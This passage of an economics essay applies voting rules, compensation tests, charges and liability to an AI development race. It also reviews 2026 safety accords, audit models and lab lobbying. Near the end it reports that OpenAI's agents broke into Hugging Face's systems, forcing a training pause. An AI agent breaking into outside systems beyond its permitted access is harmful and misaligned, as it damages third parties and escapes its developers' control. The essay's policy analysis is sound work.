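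However, the truce is worth 6 to the ten of them together, and any one of them can block it. Each neighbour may therefore refuse to vote for the bill until the others give her most of the 6. Buchanan and Tullock, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, write that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent. They expect voters to do better the more stubborn and unreasonable they appear, and they expect large groups hardly ever to agree. If the bill needs only nine votes out of ten, the others can ignore a single holdout, but they can also pass a bill that taxes her far more than the truce is worth to her.

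Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off. The more votes a decision needs, the less harm each person can expect from decisions made against their wishes, but the more time and effort everybody spends reaching agreement. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort. In an invented example with 100 voters, suppose that when a decision needs K votes, the expected harm is 1.5 × (100 − K) and the time and effort is K²/100.

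| Votes required | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148.5 | 0.0 | 148.5 |
| 51 | 73.5 | 26.0 | 99.5 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The best rule here requires 75 votes. About 38 votes would be best if the expected harm were half as great, and unanimity would be best if it were twice as great. A simple majority of 51 has no special status in this example, and Buchanan and Tullock see no general reason to prefer 51% of voters to 49%.

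They do think people will want stricter rules for decisions that could cost someone their property. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the nearby owners to agree before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land. If a rule like this covered untested chemical plants, C could refuse and there would be no race.

### Agreeing to be coerced

People can accept a way of making decisions and still dislike some of the decisions. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that people might unanimously agree to a rule that does not require unanimity, if each of them would lose less from being outvoted occasionally than from bargaining over everything.

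The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument about shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herder on a common pasture gets the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders ruin the pasture. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would only reward people who ignored them. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He added that people need not enjoy such coercion, just as they grumble about taxes but accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience.

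In Game 1, both racers would accept the mutual coercion of an umpire who fines a company for racing. Hardin's formula also lets the majority coerce a minority that did not agree. He can defend this only by arguing that the minority accepted the procedure or that the alternative is worse. He relied partly on the second argument, conceding that the arrangements might be unjust but preferring injustice to total ruin.

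The claim that the minority accepted the procedure is weak when applied to many outsiders. Few people have ever signed a constitution, and Buchanan and Tullock simply assume unanimity at the constitutional stage. Their analysis also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on, and they admit that it has little relevance to a society divided into permanent camps, one of which already has the upper hand. Two companies that vote together on every question about their own race are such a camp, so C can't expect to win the next vote. If C lives across a national border, C hasn't accepted the procedure even in theory.

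### Counting heads

Suppose everyone affected votes on whether to have the race or the truce, with one vote for the owner of each company. The last column of this table shows how the truce changes everyone's combined payoff.

| Case | Votes for the race | Votes for the truce | Change in total from the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, one neighbour who loses 8 from the race | 2 | 1 | +6 |
| Game 2, eight neighbours who lose 1 each | 2 | 8 | +6 |
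| Game 2, eight neighbours who lose 0.1 each | 2 | 8 | −1.2 |
| Game 3, one patient who loses 5 from the truce | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Game 3, eight patients who share the loss of 5 | 8 | 2 | −3 |

With a single outsider, the majority chooses the option with the lower total in both games. The two companies outvote a neighbour who loses 8 in one game and a patient who loses 5 in the other, gaining 2 between them each time. When eight people share the harm, they win both votes. But they would also stop the race in Game 2 if each of them lost almost nothing from it, because every vote counts the same however much the voter stands to lose.

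Spreading the same harm over more people therefore makes a private deal less likely but a majority for the rule more likely, provided that the victims can vote. If seven of the eight neighbours live outside the town that holds the vote, the companies again win by two votes to one. People who will live beside the sites in fifty years also have no vote.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists have long wanted to account for the size of gains and losses without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Averaging the readings does not help, because there is no particular reason to weight them one way rather than another.

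The Pareto test avoids the comparison, but very few policies pass it. Friedman points out in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that almost any change that affects many people harms someone. The legal scholar Choi writes in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* that a ban on dumping toxic waste in a lake fails the test, however poisonous the waste, because it harms the factory owner.

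Hicks adopted a solution from the economist Nicholas Kaldor. A change passes their compensation test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes him as saying that whether the landlords should be compensated is a political question, on which economists as such can hardly pronounce.

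If the payoffs are in money that people can transfer, the test gives the right results where majority voting did not. The truce passes in Game 2 because C could easily cover the companies' loss of 2. It fails in Game 3 because the companies' gain of 2 could not make up the patient's loss of 5.

The result of the test can depend on how we measure a loss, though. If C has only 1 to spend in Game 2, C can't compensate the companies for leaving the race, and the companies still can't compensate C for leaving the truce. Whichever outcome people already have would then survive the test, because C is poor.

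The opposite problem, in which a change and its reversal both pass, is better known. The economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered it in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) gives a small example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Before the project | After the project |
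|---|---|---|
| Mr 1 | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ms 2 | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the project, Ms 2 could give Mr 1 a unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would be back where she started, so the project passes. But once it is done, cancelling it would pass too. Mr 1 would have two units of wheat again and could give one to Ms 2. She would have one of each, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would be no worse off than under the project.

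Scitovsky called this absurd, and proposed that a change should pass only if its reversal fails. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* shows that, even under this rule, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. Feldman describes a stricter test by the economist Paul Samuelson, which covers every way of dividing up what each option makes possible. It avoids reversals, but Choi notes that stricter tests leave more pairs of options unranked.

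Writers disagree somewhat about how much reversals matter in practice. Just and colleagues show that reversals can't happen if people want more of each good as they get richer and the new policy keeps every earlier option available. Interfluidity replies that most policies give up some of one thing to get more of another. A truce in a race usually does this too, by delaying a product to make it safer. Just and colleagues would answer that a government can compare many intermediate speeds, which removes most of the difficulty. A reversal also seems unlikely to change the verdict when one side's loss is much larger than the other's gain. The risk is greater when the two are close, or when the people affected differ greatly in wealth.

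A more basic objection is that a person who could have been compensated, but wasn't, has not consented to anything. Interfluidity points out that a merely "potential" improvement is of no use to anyone. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Pareto himself thought compensation should count only if somebody carries it out. Buchanan and Tullock agree, and treat the payment that secures a person's consent as the only reliable measure of their loss. The compensation test can therefore support the claim that a rule does more good than harm, but not that the losers would have no complaint.

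Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* raises another challenge for people who favour imposed rules. If the winners could pay the losers, why haven't they? Anyone who blames bargaining costs has to explain why they stop private deals but not the state. For the eight neighbours there is a good explanation, since the state can make everyone contribute. But that explanation doesn't work if a private deal fails because nobody knows how dangerous the plants are, since officials may not know either.

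### Charging for the harm

A government can also leave the companies free to race but make them pay for the danger. In Game 2, each company that races harms C by 4, whatever the other does. If it has to pay a charge of 4 to the treasury, the payoffs become:

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, −4 |
| **A races** | 0, 1, −4 | −1, −1, −8 |

Going slow is now dominant, because it gives A 2 instead of 0 if B goes slow, and 1 instead of −1 if B races. Both companies finish their tests and nobody pays the charge. Compared with the race without a charge, C gains 8 and each company gets 2 instead of 3.

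In Game 1, a fine gave the companies an outcome both wanted. Here the charge leaves each company worse off by 1, so they will oppose it, and they can truthfully say they never agreed to it. If the government thinks the companies deserve compensation, it can tax C a little over 2 and give them the money, which leaves all three better off than in the race. Whether they deserve it depends on whether they had any right to endanger C.

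Any charge above 2 would stop this race. But if officials set it at 4, the harm racing does to C, they need to know only that harm, and each company can work out what racing is worth to it. A company that stood to gain 6 would pay the charge and race. That would raise the total payoff, since C would lose 4 and the rival 1, but C would still be in danger without having agreed to it. If the money went to C, the charge would at least cover the loss.

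### When there is nothing to collect

Courts can do much the same thing after an accident by making the company pay for the damage. If A knows it will have to pay for every leak, it will count the danger to C as its own cost, though it can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a company gains 2 by racing, but its untested plant has a 10% chance of a leak that does 40 worth of damage. If the company has at least 40 in assets, it expects racing to cost it 4 in damages, so it finishes its tests. If it has only 15, the expected cost falls to 1.5, so it races, and C recovers only 15 of the 40 if the plant leaks. A leak that did 4,000 worth of damage would cost the company the same 15, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. It may also put the plant in a subsidiary that owns very little, which would reduce its possible losses further.

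Liability fails completely when nobody is left to sue or to pay, as when a company closes before people fall ill. It also fails when victims cannot show which of two plants poisoned them. In a catastrophe of the kind in Gan's model, the labs lose everything they hoped to win, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to be careful. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company could survive and pay for, which are also the harms that companies can most easily insure against.

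The law could require every plant to carry insurance for the full 40. An insurer that can see whether a company has finished its tests will charge about 4 more to cover an untested plant, and the company will again prefer to go slow. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, so skipping the tests doesn't raise a company's premium. Insurers can run out of money too. One that covers a hundred plants can pay for a few leaks a year, but it may go bankrupt if all the plants share a fault and leak together.

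A charge that the company pays before opening its plant avoids most of these problems. The company can't escape it by going bankrupt later, and nobody needs to prove who caused an illness. It can also cover harm to people not yet born. But the officials who set the charge have to estimate the danger beforehand, while a court can wait to see how much damage a leak has done. If the officials put the chance of a leak at 4% instead of 10%, they will charge 1.6, and both companies will pay it and race. An error of that size would hardly be surprising for a new technology.

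If the harm could kill everyone who might have received the money, a charge can only serve as a deterrent. When the government isn't confident the charge is high enough, a direct limit on speed is safer for outsiders, although less flexible.

### What can go wrong with an imposed rule

Officials may also misjudge which game they are in. Suppose they mistake Game 3 for Game 2 and charge each company 4 for racing. Both companies go slow and get 3 instead of 2, and the patient loses 5. The charge gives the companies the truce they wanted but could not enforce, and they never have to pay it. They would have good reason to encourage the mistake, perhaps by giving officials evidence of how dangerous their plants are. A regulator that depends on companies for information is easy to mislead, and one whose staff hope to work for those companies may do little to resist.

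Buchanan and Tullock argue that the state can do people more harm than private companies can. The law fairly clearly limits what neighbours and businesses may do to one another, but they think it protects people much less clearly against public decisions. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they observe that reaching decisions takes the least time and effort when one person is in charge, but that this person can then harm everybody else. Wicksell also worried about executives who pursue private ends, and about the influence of the wealthy on parliaments even where everyone can vote.

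People also have claims that a larger total benefit does not obviously override. Majority voting and the compensation test could both allow a government to ruin one person for modest gains to many others. This is a good reason to pay people whose livelihoods a rule destroys, to let them challenge it in court, and to require more than a bare majority when a rule would severely harm a few people. These protections take time, however, and during a race outsiders remain in danger throughout the delay.

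The case for protecting people from imposed rules also applies to C, who never agreed to live beside an untested plant. If C tries to block the gates, the police will remove C, so the freedom to race is itself a rule that the state enforces against someone who objects. Rae (1975) argues more generally that a universal right of consent is impossible, because any way of making political decisions leaves some people subject to the authority of others. In Game 2, either the companies are forced to slow down or C is forced to live with the danger, so a government that does nothing because the companies refuse a truce is putting their refusal ahead of C's.

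## What AI developers have agreed to so far

In the summer of 2026, the United States government restricted two AI companies' models without waiting for an agreement between the companies. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Both measures kept finished models from customers but let the companies continue building new ones. Since then, developers have signed two voluntary agreements and Britain has proposed a third between governments, but none of the three would limit how fast anyone develops AI.

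### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

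- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise questions under competition law.

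Nobody can enforce the accord, which contains no penalties and leaves legislation for later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. The companies also don't have to publish their audit results, so rivals and the public may never learn that one of them failed.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January 2027. The companies commit only to "aim to" have their board committees meet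 by then, according to the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the companies set no date for the auditor to finish.

Several companies with a large stake in AI stayed out of the accord. According to Hindustan Times, the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer is a party. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American labs had already complained in August about rules the government was keeping private. People whom a dangerous model might harm had no part in the accord.

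Outsiders have little reason to object to the accord's terms. Better monitoring might stop a model from breaking into a hospital's computers, and none of the four layers delays a medicine or raises a price, so the accord differs from the truce in Game 3. Outsiders could still lose if Congress treats the accord as a substitute for a law that would protect them better. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

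### What audits can do to a race

Gan applies the model of three racing labs to the accord. Audits might push labs to do more safety research, so Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab must devote to it and calculates how fast the labs then choose to go.

| Share spent on safety | Share racing labs spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe if they race | Probability under the best common rule |
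|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (main case) | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Even with five times as much computing power going to safety, racing labs run a risk of more than 50%. Safety knowledge makes moving fast less dangerous but doesn't reduce the prize for arriving first, so the labs speed up. When 25% of their computing power goes to safety, they put all the rest into research and leave none for customers.

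The extra speed accounts for only part of this disappointing result. If the labs kept their research at 50%, Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 46%. Going faster therefore cancels roughly 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the additional safety work could have reduced the risk. Most of the remaining risk results from Gan's assumption that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Under that assumption, five times the spending produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The accord could achieve more if extra spending did more to speed up safety research.

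Audits might instead help labs learn more from the safety research they already do. If they learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research share to 61%, and the risk would end up at 66%.

Gan acknowledges that the model does not describe the audits themselves. An auditor with the power to halt training until a company fixed a fault would limit speed in practice, even if the agreement never mentioned speed. But under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company decides what to do next. Gan adds that turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each lab set its own pace.

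### Paris and Manchester

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

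The alerts could help a lab avoid repeating a rival's accident. But an agreement on speed would be seriously weakened if it had only the same signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down while Google and Meta remained free to overtake them, and two of the governments best placed to restrain the companies that hadn't signed would have promised nothing.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to bring in more governments. On 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

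So far the compact is a proposal that nobody has signed. Its parties would be governments, which can force companies to comply and are accountable, to varying degrees, to some of the people a race endangers. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and most countries have no seat of their own. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British law on AI. Waiting for every large economy to agree could leave people in Britain without a binding rule for a long time.

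### The argument that the labs have little to agree on

These agreements may leave out speed because the companies do not want to slow down. Sharpe (2025) wrote on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, that everyone in AI might privately think the race is mad while nobody wants to urge caution as others surge ahead (*What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*). Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on 11 May 2025.

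Barnett starts from economist Chad Jones's model, in which society weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction and stops when the extra danger outweighs the extra growth. Barnett argues that an AI lab faces much the same choice, because its founders and investors would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas a factory can dump its waste on other people. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier cures, also reach far beyond the lab that finishes first. Each lab's private calculation therefore already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". Barnett thinks that if labs choose different speeds, it is because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits, not because they are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

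This argument works if a lab's speed affects everyone's gains and losses in the same proportion. Suppose that when one of three labs speeds up, every lab loses 1 from the extra danger and gains 0.8 from the faster progress. A lab would lose 0.2 overall by speeding up, so it holds back, which is also best for the three together. Gan's labs behave the same way if they publish every discovery at once.

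But suppose that speeding up also lets the lab take business worth 0.5 from its two rivals. It then gains 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, so it speeds up, and its rivals do too for the same reason. Once all three have sped up, the business they took from one another cancels out. Each has gained 2.4 from progress and lost 3 to the danger, so each is 0.6 worse off, even though all three share fully in the risk.

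The disagreement is therefore about how much of the benefit a lab can keep from its rivals by arriving first. A follow-up comment in the same discussion concedes that a small lead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that labs may take more risk as a result. But it argues that this effect is too weak to make the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. It adds that export controls, tariffs and regulation push toward a slower pace, because everyone shares the losses from slower progress while the politicians who cause it get the credit. This could be right, but the comment does not estimate how strong either pressure is.

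Barnett's argument is weaker for outsiders than for the racers. A founder and a stranger may face the same chance of dying, but the founder may also become extremely rich if all goes well, and so will accept a higher risk than the stranger would, even if both value their lives equally. Many accidents short of extinction would also harm strangers without harming the founder.

### A test of what the labs want

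The follow-up comment proposes a way to tell whether labs would prefer a limit on everybody and race only because they feel they must. If so, they should be lobbying for measures that slow everyone down, while going as fast as they can in the meantime. The commenter knew of no such lobbying in 2025 and took its absence as a sign that labs do not want to go much slower.

The test is sensible, but it can mislead in both directions. A lab that would welcome a common rule may not lobby for one if it thinks foreign rivals would ignore the rule, or if it hopes another lab will lobby instead. A lab may also ask for a rule because the rule would hurt smaller competitors more than itself. It helps to compare the behavior we would expect from a lab that would gain from a common rule, as in Game 1, with the behavior we would expect from one that prefers the race, as in Game 2.

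| What a lab does | If it would gain from a common rule | If it prefers the race |
|---|---|---|
| Says it would slow down if its rivals did | Very likely | Fairly likely, because saying so costs little |
| Keeps racing while there is no rule | Likely | Likely |
| Drops a promise to pause alone | Likely | Likely |
| Lobbies for a binding limit on everyone's speed | Likely | Unlikely, unless the limit would hurt its rivals more |
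| Opposes such a limit when lawmakers propose one | Unlikely, unless foreign rivals would escape it | Likely |

### What the labs have stated

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei said they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. Their remarks prompted Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei's September essay, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

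Such statements move the odds only a little. Suppose we think it equally likely that a given lab would gain from a common rule and that it would not. If 95% of labs that would gain say they would slow down together, and 70% of the others say so for the good publicity, hearing one say it raises the probability that it would gain from 50% to only 58%. (These percentages are invented.)

Some of the statements are more persuasive because they are awkward for the company. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. A lab whose staff believe this has a strong reason to want a limit. But Hubinger was giving a personal view, and the people who decide how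 fast a company moves may believe the danger is much smaller.

### What the labs have lobbied for

The evidence on lobbying has changed since 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a global mechanism to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company thought a slowdown would probably be good, but only if labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under rules everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026). OpenAI argued for a different approach that week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late July, however, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*.

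Both companies endorsed the petition, which comes close to the kind of lobbying that would count under the test. But the signatories ask the government only to help develop tools for slowing AI in the future. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. A lab could sign the petition while believing that today's pace is about right, which is roughly what Barnett would expect.

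Support also varied by company. Soon after publication, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's, and that xAI was conspicuously absent. A common rule needs every company's agreement, so support at one company can't show that the race is inefficient for the racers as a group.

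In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have required no licence for outside evaluators and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

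The bill is hard to reconcile with an urgent wish to slow all developers down. Blocking one dangerous model in court does not slow work on the next, and the court may need evidence that is available only after the model has done harm. Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger, or that a limit on American labs should wait for an agreement with China. Its request for permission to discuss joint limits with competitors is better evidence that it wants such limits, although critics suspect that the large companies want the exemption for other purposes.

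### What the labs have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" criticised it for this, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They may be right that the public is less safe without the promise. But even a lab that badly wanted a common rule could have dropped such a promise, since a lab that holds back alone loses its lead and removes only part of the danger.

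In the comments on Sharpe's post, Carl Shulman favoured international agreements but opposed an early pause by the United States alone, arguing that it would let China draw closer and leave less time for caution when the danger is greatest. Larks replied that China might slow down too if it had been copying American models. Shulman agreed that this would happen to some extent but still expected the gap to narrow.

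The labs have kept racing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about five weeks after endorsing the petition. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, and Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because racing is the dominant choice in both games, this behavior doesn't help us tell them apart, however hypocritical it looks.

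OpenAI has also held back on its own. Altman said the company had to pause its model training in July after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because its safety work was unfinished, Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reported. A company has selfish reasons to stop and repair a system that has attacked another company. The training pause therefore shows that OpenAI will slow down when the danger to itself is plain, but not whether it would accept a limit when its models seem to be working well.

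### Bills that would make the labs choose

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the government's measures in the summer, this requirement would control releases more directly than research.

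The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further in two ways that matter for a race. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, so they would bear more of the danger they create and have more to gain from a truce. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could become a common rule for every lab under American law. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as the race lasts in Gan's main case.

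If the labs lobby for the power to limit capability growth, and accept limits that would restrict them as much as their rivals, this will be much better evidence that they would gain from a common rule than anything they said at Davos. If they try to have that power removed, they may simply fear losing to China, which an American law does not bind. They could show that this is their real objection by supporting the same limit on condition that China adopts it too.
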